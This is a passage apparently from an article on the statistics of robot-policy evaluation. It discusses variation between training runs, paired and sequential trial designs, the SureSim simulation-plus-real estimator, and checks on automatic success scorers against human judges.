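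Variation between runs can be much larger than that. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations and gave each policy ten attempts. The arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them. Those four rates have a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, and chance variation over ten attempts would account for only about 16. The four policies' errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%.

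RoboSeed has the opposite design, with many episodes but one training run per model. It compares two versions of a robot policy, built on language models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. Their training losses were nearly identical, and they succeeded in 85.50% and 83.83% of 10,000 episodes each. The difference is more than three standard errors if only the episodes vary, so the smaller policy is very probably better on these tasks. That doesn't establish that the smaller model would do better again after retraining, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that it would.

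Tasks are a third source of variation. Kim and colleagues accounted for it by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks, then a random sample of training runs within each, and recalculating the average correlation. For validation loss, the 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.93. The average was very uncertain even with 80 training runs, because there were only eight tasks.

### Getting more from each trial

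Testing both policies from the same starting states can reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose their success rates are 90% and 93%, and that only the better policy succeeds in 4% of the starting states, only the other succeeds in 1%, and both have the same result in the rest. Then about 430 paired episodes are enough, instead of 1,350. The reduction disappears if the two policies' failures are unrelated.

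Experimenters can also stop early when one policy is clearly better, but they need a test designed for early stopping. If they run an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 19%. Badithela and colleagues describe sequential comparison methods that keep the error rate within the chosen limit whenever the experimenter stops. These methods save the most trials when the difference between the policies is large.

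Badithela and colleagues' own method, SureSim, combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The experimenter recreates each real trial in the simulator, with the same objects and positions, and runs further simulated trials from the same range of conditions. The estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 74% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 40 paired trials, it succeeds 70% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot. Subtracting this 10-point gap from 74% gives an estimated success rate of 64% on the robot.

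This improves on the 40 real trials only if the simulator predicts the result of individual trials. If the two results differ in 10% of the pairs, always because the robot failed where the simulation succeeded, the standard error is about 4.9 points, compared with 7.7 for the real trials alone. If they differ in 30% of the pairs, in both directions, the standard error rises to 8.6, which is worse than using the real trials alone. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments with a diffusion policy and π0, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. They also give an example where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

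### Checking the scorer

More episodes cannot correct a faulty success rule. Zhou and colleagues had people judge the same simulated attempts that their program had scored. The program's success rates correlated with the judges' at 0.858, and the share of stages completed correlated with the human marks at 0.861. These correlations support using the program to compare many policies, but they are between averages for groups of attempts and would be just as high if the program always scored ten points above the judges. A table showing how often the program and the judges disagreed in each direction on individual attempts would reveal such a bias.

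Human judgments also need to be checked for consistency. Ten volunteers shared the work, and one person judged each screen. Each attempt appeared on three to five screens seen by different people, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

Records can also contradict each other. Ma and colleagues found duplicate outputs for 101 tasks in their LIBERO-Plus results, and three of those tasks had one output marked as a success and another as a failure. They kept the most recent output, and also calculated that counting all three tasks as failures or all three as successes would keep the total between 80.01% and 80.04%. The averaging method made a bigger difference, since their reported 80.03% counts every variant equally, while averaging the scores for the seven categories of change gives 81.2%.

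Small scoring error rates matter more when success rates are high. Cowling corrected 27 of 1,340 labels (2%) after checking the camera recordings. If a scorer mislabels 2% of successes and 2% of failures, a policy with a true success rate of 97% appears to succeed 95.1% of the time, and about 40% of its recorded failures are really successes. On a benchmark with scores this high, people should review every recorded failure and a random sample of the recorded successes.
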